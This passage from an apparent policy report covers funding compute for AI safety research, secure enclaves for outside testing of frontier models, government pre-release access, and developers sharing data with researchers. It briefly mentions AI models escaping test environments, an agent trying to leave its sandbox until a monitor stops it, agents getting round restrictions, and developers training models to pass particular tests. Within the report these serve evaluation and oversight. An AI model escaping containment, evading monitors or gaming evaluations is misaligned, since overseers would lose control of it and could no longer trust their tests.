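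In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre is responsible for running the website, training users, turning the NAIRR pilot into a permanent service and coordinating the organisations that supply resources. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), prohibits the centre from using the award to buy or run the main research hardware. The centre also can't run competitions to choose and fund new resources.

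The award is $7 million a year. If NSF had allowed the centre to spend all of it on renting chips at $3 an hour, the centre could have kept about 270 of them running all year. Spending the money on staff may do more good, since academics who don't know how to use a large computer gain little from more hours on it. But this works only while other agencies and companies keep supplying the compute. If they cut their contributions, researchers would have less compute to share, even with a better website.

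NSF announced its regional hubs in August 2026. Under *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), it offers about $100 million in total and expects to make around ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each, usually over five years. Universities and other research organisations apply on behalf of a consortium that can include state governments, companies and charities. The consortium has to raise all the money for computers, cloud services, data and software, while NSF pays for technical staff, training and coordination.

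This could bring in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and NSF encourages hubs to include small colleges. But a state that already has a donor for a computer is in the best position to apply, and the federal money may add little compute there. A state without a donor could ask for a planning grant but would still have to find someone to pay for the chips. The first proposals were due in November 2026, so it is too early to know which kind of state will benefit.

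Neither programme reserves a share of its computing power for safety research. One of NAIRR's four official goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust", which gives safety researchers a good basis for applying. The hubs have no such goal, and NSF will judge them on measures including scientific output, training and use of the equipment. NSF's summary of the NAIRR pilot gives the total number of projects but not the number that concern safety.

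Both programmes are separate from the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative led by the Department of Energy. The mission serves science in general, and its aims include building a national AI platform and getting more results from research spending. NSF is nonetheless looking for ways to support it, according to FedScoop, and the operations centre's deputy director told Bruch that the centre is aligned with it. But a new supercomputer for fusion or drug discovery increases the supply of compute for AI safety only if safety researchers can apply to use it. Money for the Genesis Mission should not count as safety funding just because it pays for AI.

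### Compute reserved for safety

The Center for AI Safety has a small, specialised cluster of 256 A100s and a team to help users. The center lists dozens of papers that relied on the cluster, including work on attacks, lie detection and ways of making models forget dangerous knowledge. If all 256 chips ran constantly, they would supply about 2.2 million GPU hours a year, enough for nearly 190 projects of 11,800 hours each, or for training one model with 70 billion weights and little else.

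By April 2025 the center had closed applications and said its capacity was mainly for professors. By September 2025 it was accepting new outside users only if they held AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a charity. This rule has an advantage over the UK system, because the people who win compute also have money for staff. But it excludes researchers with other funders, however good their projects are.

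Users can run only safety projects that the center has approved in advance, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs. The center's *New Project Approval Form* warns that chips may be impossible to reserve before conference deadlines. Researchers in one field tend to have the same deadlines, so a safety-only cluster will probably have sharper peaks in demand than one that also serves climate scientists and biologists. Cloud vouchers for the busiest weeks could help if cloud providers had chips available.

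Nvidia promised a much larger donation in the UK on 14 October 2026. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that Nvidia pledged compute worth $250 million over five years, at $50 million a year. The compute is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nvidia will pay for time on UK-based clouds that belong to its partner programme. Most of the compute is for the wider UK safety and security community, and some is for projects at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

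Nvidia had not agreed on the cloud providers, the technical design or the commercial terms when it announced the pledge. It did not name a body to choose the projects or say how long applicants would wait. The pledge's dollar value is also Nvidia's own figure. If the company counts each GPU hour at a list price of $6 when large customers pay $3, $50 million of donated compute is worth $25 million to a team that could have bought it at the lower price.

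The schemes differ most in who can apply and whether safety projects have to compete with others.

| Scheme | Who can apply | Who chooses | Reserved for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | US researchers and educators | An NSF-led partnership, with private partners involved in allocating what they give | No, but trust and security are among its goals |
| NSF regional hubs | Consortia apply to NSF, and researchers then apply to a hub | NSF chooses hubs, and each hub allocates its compute | No |
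| AIRR, small awards | UK researchers and companies | UKRI and government staff, partly by lottery | No |
| AIRR, 2026 open access call | UK researchers and companies | Fellow applicants score proposals, then officials decide, partly by lottery | No |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Holders of Schmidt Sciences safety grants, as of September 2025 | The center | Yes |
| Nvidia's UK pledge | Mostly the wider UK safety and security community | Not announced | Yes, for work on AI agents |

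### What $50 million a year buys

The number of chips that Nvidia's pledge would keep running depends on the rental price. At $3 an hour, a chip costs $26,280 for a year of 8,760 hours, so $50 million pays for about 1,900 chips. At $2 an hour it pays for about 2,850, and at $5 for about 1,140. These prices are assumptions that span a plausible range, since prices vary with chip type, contract length and market conditions.

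At $3 per GPU hour, the pledge would buy about 16.7 million GPU hours a year. That is seven times the capacity of the Center for AI Safety's cluster and about a third of Isambard-AI's. It would cover more than 1,600 projects the size of a small AIRR award.

AI developers have far more computing power. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started up its Colossus cluster in 2024, it said the cluster had 100,000 Nvidia chips. The 1,900 chips would be about 2% of that, and developers have built larger clusters since. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to compute infrastructure in 2025 alone, which is 6,000 times Nvidia's annual pledge.

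Whether 1,900 chips is a lot therefore depends on how researchers use them. At four chips per team, they would serve 475 teams at once. If each team had four people, that would be 1,900 researchers, and the UK may not have that many working on the safety of AI agents. If it doesn't, extra money would do more good spent on salaries than on more compute. Alternatively, twelve teams could each have 1.4 million chip-hours a year, enough to train several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and compare them, or to run very large open models through long tests.

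### Is public compute too small or too old?

Critics of public compute often argue that governments will always have fewer chips than AI developers, and that the chips in a public machine will be out of date by the time it is ready.

Ellen Zegura, then NSF's acting head of computer science, accepted part of this in January 2026. According to FedScoop, she said that NSF would be priced out of the very highest end of computing. She argued that researchers should have broad access to the next level down, where newer and more disruptive ideas have a better chance. But she said "you have to be in shooting distance" of the highest end, because otherwise there would be no path from testing an idea to using it on a large scale.

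A university doesn't need to train a frontier model to develop a lie detector for AI models. If the detector works on models with 1 billion, 7 billion and 70 billion weights, a developer has some reason to try it on a still larger model, and much more reason than if it had only worked on the smallest. Public compute has to support models large enough to show the behaviour being studied, and let researchers test whether their method still works as models grow.

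By that standard, Isambard-AI is large enough. Its 5,448 chips, each up to three times as fast as an A100, could together train a model with very roughly 190 billion weights in a month. No safety team could expect to get the whole machine for that long. The limit comes from how officials divide it between users. They could change that without buying more chips, but they would have to turn away many smaller projects, which may be worth more in total.

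The gap to the frontier is growing, however. The UK plans to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", a measure of computing speed, between 2025 and 2030. This is a twentyfold increase, or about 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the cost of developing a leading model is growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would rise more than 500-fold over five years, leaving AIRR about 26 times further behind. Growth that fast may not last, since it would take the cost of one model from hundreds of millions of dollars to over $100 billion. But even if it slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the gap would widen almost fivefold.

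Much of AIRR's expansion may also come late. Isambard-AI had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at its launch, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. A new £750 million machine is due in 2030, too late for a safety researcher who needs ten times as much compute in 2027. The cloud services that the government plans to add to AIRR may matter more in the meantime.

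The complaint about age is weaker. Nvidia's finance chief said that the clouds were sold out and that customers were also fully using its older chips, including Ampere, the A100's generation. Companies would not pay for five-year-old chips that had stopped being useful. An older chip takes longer and uses more electricity to do the same work, but the results are the same for most research questions. Age becomes an obstacle when a model doesn't fit in memory, new software no longer supports the chip, or the machine wears out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warned in July 2025 that most of the UK's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Replacing them will cost money without necessarily adding capacity.

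None of this establishes how much safety research an extra GPU hour produces. UKRI could find out by comparing what winners and losers of its partial lottery publish, adjusting for the priority it gives new users. Finding that many losers dropped their projects would show a real shortage of compute, while finding that they did equally good work with compute from elsewhere would show that AIRR mainly saves the winners money.

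## Secure facilities for studying frontier models

Outside safety researchers cannot look inside a closed frontier model, however much compute they have, because the developer holds the weights. They can only query the model through an interface or study an open model instead. Developers have good reason to guard the weights. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and share it, and the developer could never be sure of recovering every copy.

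In February 2023, Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, appeared later that year on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* to illustrate accidental exposure, one of seven security risks of outside access that they identify. They wrote the study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. With a secure facility, researchers would go to the model instead of receiving a copy of it.

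### Levels of access

Researchers can have several levels of access between an ordinary customer's access and a copy of the weights. Each level lets them answer more questions but also adds a risk.

| Level | What a researcher can do | Research it permits | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send inputs and read outputs, with every safeguard on | Testing what ordinary users experience, including ways round the safeguards | Someone trains a rival model on the outputs |
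| Interface with safeguards reduced | Query a version that rarely refuses, or turn off its filters | Measuring dangerous abilities that refusals hide | A dishonest tester gets a willing assistant for a cyberattack |
| Fine-tuning | Retrain the model on chosen examples | Bringing out abilities or habits that questions alone don't reveal | A recipe for removing the safeguards leaks |
| Reading internals | See the probabilities behind each word and the model's internal activity | Lie detection and interpretability | A competitor learns the design or rebuilds part of the model |
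| Holding the weights | All of the above, offline and for as long as needed | Secret tests, exact repeats years later, methods that nobody planned for | Someone steals the whole model |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls the first two levels black-box, fine-tuning and a partial view of the internals grey-box, and full access to the internals white-box. The order in the table is only approximate, because a developer could allow fine-tuning while hiding the internals, or the reverse.

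Reducing the safeguards matters because it lets testers see what an attacker could learn from a model by getting round its refusals. If a model refuses every question about making a virus more infectious, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the information or has been trained to withhold it.

Seeing even a small part of a model's internals can save testers a lot of work. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token it might choose. Suppose a tester wants to know how likely a model is to give a particular dangerous reply that is ten tokens long. If each token has a probability of 0.4 given the ones before it, the whole reply has a probability of 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 9,500. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate this from a single run, while one who can only read outputs would need about 28,600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing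 the reply even once. The saving is smaller in practice, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. However, outsiders can also use the probabilities to work out parts of a model's design.

Reading a model's internal activity would let researchers try the kind of lie detector that Goyal and colleagues built on open models. Being able to change that activity is even more useful, because researchers can suppress a pattern that appears whenever a model lies and see whether the lying stops. If it continues, the pattern was probably a by-product of lying and not a cause.

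Research projects need different levels of access to frontier models. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. Evaluating a model's behaviour mostly required only querying it, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research required the most access, often including the ability to change the model's internals. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviour that only the most capable models show because they couldn't get suitable access, though the interviews can't show how common this is.

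Access also has to last long enough to be useful. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run their existing tests, but they will struggle to design a new one for something unexpected.

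### Research interfaces and safe harbours

Developers could offer most of these levels without anyone building a facility. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API", a version of the customer interface with extra functions for trusted researchers. Researchers would see the probabilities behind each output, fine-tune the model and learn more about how the developer trained it. The developer would keep old versions available so that researchers could finish a study or repeat someone else's. It would also offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size, to help researchers work out what causes a behaviour.

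The weights would stay on the developer's servers under this proposal. The developer would also decide who gets access, and could see every query unless it took steps to prevent this.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes obstacles to safety research at the lowest level of access. AI companies' terms of service prohibited many of the tests safety researchers need to run, such as trying to get a model to produce dangerous instructions. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, and researchers feared lawsuits. In informal discussions with others in the field, Longpre and colleagues heard of people studying milder attacks than they otherwise would, or sharing their findings only with close contacts.

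"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such research. Criminals might claim to be researchers, so a company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide whose accounts to protect. Alternatively, it could give researchers a transparent way to appeal against a suspension.

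Safe harbours cost the taxpayer almost nothing, and they could help people who would never get into a secure facility. But they only make existing access legally safer to use, so even a fully protected researcher still can't see a closed model's internals.

Developers have since adopted parts of the research interface. Customers can fine-tune some closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. Charnock and colleagues still describe access as inconsistent, but they report that some recent evaluators had more time than before and could read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers give deeper access mostly to evaluators they have chosen, which does little for the uninvited researchers whom Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect.

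### How a secure facility would work

A university team might build a lie detector on open models and want to test it on a closed one. The team would need to read the model's internal activity, which the developer won't allow through its ordinary interface. A secure facility could allow this with a series of safeguards, each of which has a cost.

Before admitting a team, the facility's staff would check the researchers' identities, employers and funding, and might require a security clearance. This vetting makes it harder for a spy or a competitor to get in, but it could take months and exclude good researchers, particularly foreign nationals. If a developer does the vetting, it can leave out its critics. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees helped people get into its access programmes.

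The model would run on computers with no internet connection, in a room where visitors can't bring phones or drives. This isolation stops a visitor from sending the weights out. It also helps keep the model from escaping, which is a concern after the test escapes of 2026. But the team can't download missing software or send outputs to another company's model for scoring, and experiments with web-browsing agents need a simulated web. Researchers from other cities also have to travel to the facility.

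Encrypted processing protects the model from the people who run the building, and it protects the team's tests from the developer. Ordinary encryption covers data in storage or in transit, but a computer normally decrypts data to work on it. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory even while programs use it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two parties with secrets can share an enclave.

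1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, which let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt its memory. It also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running.
3. The developer and the researchers each compare the fingerprint with that of software they trust. If it matches, the developer sends in the weights and the researchers send in their tests.
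4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. A side can hide part of its code if the hidden part uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the code, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

This has little effect on speed. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, the slowdown is under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Chip makers achieved this partly by giving up some resistance to physical attack, so the room still needs guards. The arrangement limits research freedom more than speed, because the developer has to approve the code, so it learns roughly what the team is looking for and can block a study it dislikes.

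Encryption doesn't stop the team's own program from copying the model's internals into its results, so someone has to check the results before they leave the facility. Limiting their size protects well against theft of the weights. If each project could take out 10 megabytes, it would take 200,000 projects to remove a two-terabyte model. But a description of the model's design or a method for defeating its safeguards might fit on one page, and a person would have to read the results to catch either.

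A size limit would also keep some legitimate results inside the facility. A sparse autoencoder that sorts 10,000 internal signals into a million features, for example, contains about 20 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes. If the team couldn't take it out, other researchers would have to come to the facility to check the team's findings.

Finally, the facility would log who ran what and which results left. Logs help staff notice a slow theft over many visits and find out what went wrong after a leak, although by then the weights may be gone. But logs also reveal what the team is testing, and a developer that reads them could train its next model to pass that particular test. An independent operator would therefore have to hold the logs and show the developer only what it needs to investigate a suspected leak. Accounts should also expire with the project, since access that continues after its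 authorised period is another of Hurel and colleagues' seven risks.

The human checks would slow research far more than the encryption would. If a project takes 20 rounds of experiments, each with ten hours of computing, a 7% slowdown from encryption adds 14 hours. If approving the code and checking the results each take one working day per round, they add 40 working days, twice the minimum period in the EU's code. The team could reduce the delay by developing its code on an open model and bringing only the finished version into the facility. This works for an existing lie detector but works badly for exploratory research, where each result determines the next experiment.

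### Working prototypes

Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or at OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, have tested an enclave of this kind. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with prompts that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. Neither institute had to show Google its prompts, and Google didn't have to hand over the model's weights.

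This is a considerable advance on the first pilot in 2024, in which OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic ran five rows of a dataset through GPT-2, an old model with public weights. Everyone involved in that pilot had to be online at the same time. The new system partly solves the problem testers face when they send secret questions through a developer's interface.

The protection was weaker than the design is meant to provide, though. An enclave keeps a secret as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against the user. Google was both the model's owner and the cloud provider, so AVERI was relying partly on the company it was hiding its prompts from. A Google service also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Gemini needed some proprietary code that AVERI couldn't inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. A public facility could avoid having the model's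 owner as the cloud provider by hosting the enclave on computers that belong to neither party. This may be a better use of public money than duplicating the encryption software.

The prototype also does not yet meet the lie-detector team's needs. AVERI put in questions and got back answers, but the team wants results drawn from the model's internals, and such results are harder to check for leaks. The prototype ran on a single chip, and a trillion-weight model needs far more. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters as their next step. They already consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

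Companies are developing similar services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave, with a public statement of which versions of the model and its instructions Microsoft has approved. Anthropic has published a technical approach that also keeps prompts private. Companies have reasons to pay for this technology themselves, so governments may need to fund only the parts that researchers need but commercial customers don't.

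One such part is proof that the model in the enclave is the one the developer sells, since a developer could submit a safer model instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove an evaluation ran on a particular model without revealing the model's details. This would help most if the developer also ran its public service on such hardware, because testers could then confirm that the two models match.

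### Government access to unreleased models

Governments currently get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI's predecessor signed the first American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as all the major frontier developers in the US, although Meta is not among them.

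CAISI is also interested in enclaves. In March 2026, it began working with OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

Outside researchers learn little from this access. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress began asking why. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that it was reporting informally to a White House office, and critics worry that this could lead it to alter or mute its findings. Some secrecy is sensible, such as about how to attack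 a power grid. An unpublished evaluation may also lead a developer to fix a flaw, but it adds nothing to the public knowledge on which the economic case for funding research mostly rests.

A separate American process covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, asks participating developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive it. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September 2026.

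The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory independently assess frontier models. These centres already have secure facilities and specialist staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Using them would probably be cheaper than building new ones. However, their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so a university team with a lie detector for AI models might still have nowhere to test it on frontier models.

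The UK has spent more on testing than the US but has less influence over the companies. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and developers usually let it test new models before release. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

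Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official as saying that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. It isn't clear whether the policy was the reason for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

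In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, presents this as a reversal by the US. The Indian Express points out that the announcement did not list all the models. Narayan named only Google's, while the September reports were about OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked how long the access would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

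### Paying for a facility without a model

AISI had money, staff, guaranteed compute and three years of good relations with developers. It still did not get access to at least one important model, and a request from a foreign government put its access to others in doubt. More British spending on buildings or chips would not have prevented either problem.

A secure facility is what Teece calls a specialised asset, because it is of little use without models to study, while the developer can sell its model whether or not the facility opens. This gives the developer, and the government that regulates it, most of the bargaining power.

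A facility's cost per project depends on how long developers keep supplying models. A hypothetical facility costs $20 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and it serves 30 projects a year. If developers supply models for five years, it serves 150 projects at about $467,000 each. If they withdraw after one year and it closes, it has served 30 projects at $1 million each, assuming the building has no other use.

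A government can limit this loss by getting commitments before it builds. A useful agreement would specify how many models the developer will supply, at which level of access, for how long, and on what grounds it can withdraw one. The government could also rent enclaves from a cloud provider for the first projects to see whether developers keep their commitments. Open models such as Kimi K3 could keep a facility partly in use during a dispute, but researchers can already study those elsewhere, so studying them justifies a secure room only when the research itself is dangerous. A legal duty to grant access would give a government more leverage, though mainly over companies within its jurisdiction.

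### Another place to steal from

Developers can object that every new site with a copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If each site had a 1% chance of theft per year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that a model would be stolen within five years would be 5% with one site and 22% with five. Real sites would differ in their security, and skilled attackers would probably choose the weakest one. A facility with models from several developers would also be a more valuable target than any single developer's servers.

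The objection is a convincing argument against sending copies of a model's weights to universities, as Meta's experience with LLaMA suggests. It is weaker against an enclave that receives the weights for one evaluation and then deletes them. Researchers can also work at the developer's offices or through its servers, which requires no new copy. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards like these, along with escorts, document-review rooms and similar practices from other industries, can probably make deeper access acceptably safe.

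However, working on the developer's premises makes researchers less independent. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices created no new target for thieves, but they couldn't pursue every lead.

A thief gains less from a model that its developer has already replaced, so a facility could begin with year-old models. These would suit research on methods, such as testing whether a lie detector developed on open models works on a closed one, but would be much less useful for finding out what the newest models can do.

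Theft of the weights is only one danger. Hurel and colleagues point out that an attacker can use seemingly low-risk access to gain more access, for example through a stolen password. A badly run interface could therefore be more dangerous than a well-run facility that offers deeper access.

These considerations favour keeping most outside research close to the existing copies of the weights, with a public body in charge of vetting, logs and checks on results. A separate site is easier to justify when the developer's control would undermine the research, as when outsiders want to check the developer's claims about its model's safety.

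## Access to data held by AI developers

Developers keep records of how people use their frontier models, what has gone wrong with them and what data they were trained on, but share few of these records. Examining a model in a secure facility would not give outsiders this information. Many of the records also concern people who never agreed to take part in research, a problem that arises less often with access to the model itself.

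### The missing data

Logs of real conversations would let researchers measure how often a model harms or misleads people outside the laboratory. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 1,000 cases daily. Developers keep the logs closed mainly for privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and removing names doesn't help much if the story identifies the person.

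Reports of incidents and near misses would show which safeguards fail and which ones catch those failures. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a monitor stops it, other companies could learn from the attempt. But companies are reluctant to share frank reports that could become evidence in a lawsuit. A report may also reveal a system's weaknesses to attackers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, but a near miss has no victim, so the developer would have to disclose it.

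Access to training data would help researchers explain where a model's abilities and habits come from. They could check whether the answers to a test were in the data, or whether a model's tendency to flatter users came from its initial training text or from later training. Developers treat the data as a trade secret because a rival could copy their choice of data. A list of sources could also help copyright owners sue.

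Logs of AI agents working inside AI companies would show how much research the agents do, how closely people check it, and whether the agents try to get round restrictions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that the existing evidence, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how companies use these systems and may miss wider effects, such as whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. The logs contain source code and plans for unreleased models, so companies have strong commercial and security reasons not to share them.

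Hazardous biological data, such as measurements of how changes to a virus's genes affect its spread, would help researchers test whether leaving such data out of training makes a model safer. The question is pressing because, as the Institute for Progress notes, current models can design working viral genomes and outperform virologists at solving laboratory problems. This data stays closed because someone who obtained a copy could use it to train a model without safeguards. Laboratories and governments also hold such data, so researchers would have to ask them as well as developers.

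### Ways of sharing it

The simplest way for a developer to share data is to publish totals and averages. OpenAI has done this for its researchers' use of coding agents. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Publishing these figures exposes no one's code, but outsiders cannot use them to judge the quality of the agents' work, and they cannot recalculate the figures or ask for a different breakdown.

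A controlled research environment is a secure data facility where researchers can read individual records but take away only checked results. The EU plans to share health records this way. In Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, a French report on a November 2026 conference, Marie Zins of the French privacy regulator explains that researchers will analyse the records where their holders manage them. Controlled environments suit exploratory work because researchers can read some records before deciding what to measure. But researchers can also remember what they read, so someone has to vet them.

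Another method is to add random noise to published results, which protects individuals even from a reader who knows a great deal about them. The standard guarantee is differential privacy. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

Including any one person's records can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.72. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

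Suppose 1,200 of a chatbot's users asked for help with a gambling problem last month. One person can change this count by at most 1. If the developer chooses ε = 0.5, it can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/0.5 = 2 (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak). The published figure will then be within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time. Someone who sees a published figure of 1,203 learns little about any particular user, since that result is at most 1.65 times as likely with the user's records as without them.

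The protection weakens with each question, because the values of ε add up. If researchers ask 100 questions and the total has to stay at 0.5, each question gets an ε of 0.005. The scale of the noise rises to 200, and an answer of 1,200 could easily be wrong by several hundred. Noise therefore works better for a few large counts than for open-ended research. It also does little to protect trade secrets. If a company publishes the share of its research that agents do, enough noise to hide one employee still leaves the share visible to competitors.

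For more sensitive data, researchers can write a program, perhaps using invented records in the same format, and have a trusted intermediary run it on the real data and return only the answer. This could work for agent logs full of source code, or for hazardous biological data. But a program that counts known kinds of failure will miss kinds that nobody has thought of. The intermediary, like the operator of a secure facility, also has to be independent of the developer. Secure enclaves, which Trask and colleagues used to test a closed model, would reduce how much researchers and the developer have to trust the intermediary.

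### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Social media companies have withdrawn data access that they once gave researchers voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended academics' free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, makes some of this access a legal duty. Article 40 of the act applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is the closest working precedent for requiring AI developers to share data with researchers.

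Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its site. They have to go through a regulator to get internal data, such as what each user saw or the results of tests of new features. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure.

1. The company publishes a catalogue of its data. Researchers may also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out.
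2. Researchers apply through an EU website. They have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and explain how they will protect the data. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, minors or public security.
3. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, usually Ireland, checks the application. It decides whether researchers receive the data or must use a secure environment, and sends the company a formal request.
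4. The company can ask for changes, for instance because the data does not exist. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, though they can justify stricter security. Either side can end up in mediation, but the regulator keeps the final decision.
5. The company provides access, along with documents that explain the data. It can't restrict researchers' choice of analytical tools unless the formal request allows this.

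A company that thinks the researcher is not entitled to any data may also be able to appeal through the Irish courts, according to the law firm Matheson.

This route opened in October 2025. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official confirmed that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their rejected application in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026).

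In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had still not approved any researchers' applications for platform data, according to Bruns's (2026) notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Regulators question applicants over several rounds, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. Weller also found the companies' data catalogues superficial, which makes it hard for researchers to know what to request.

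Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) give a conflicting account in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They write that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. AlgorithmWatch itself describes requesting figures on how many people still visit websites after a search, in the first week that the rules allowed such requests. Weller's account is later and more general, so the request had probably not succeeded by the time Weller wrote.

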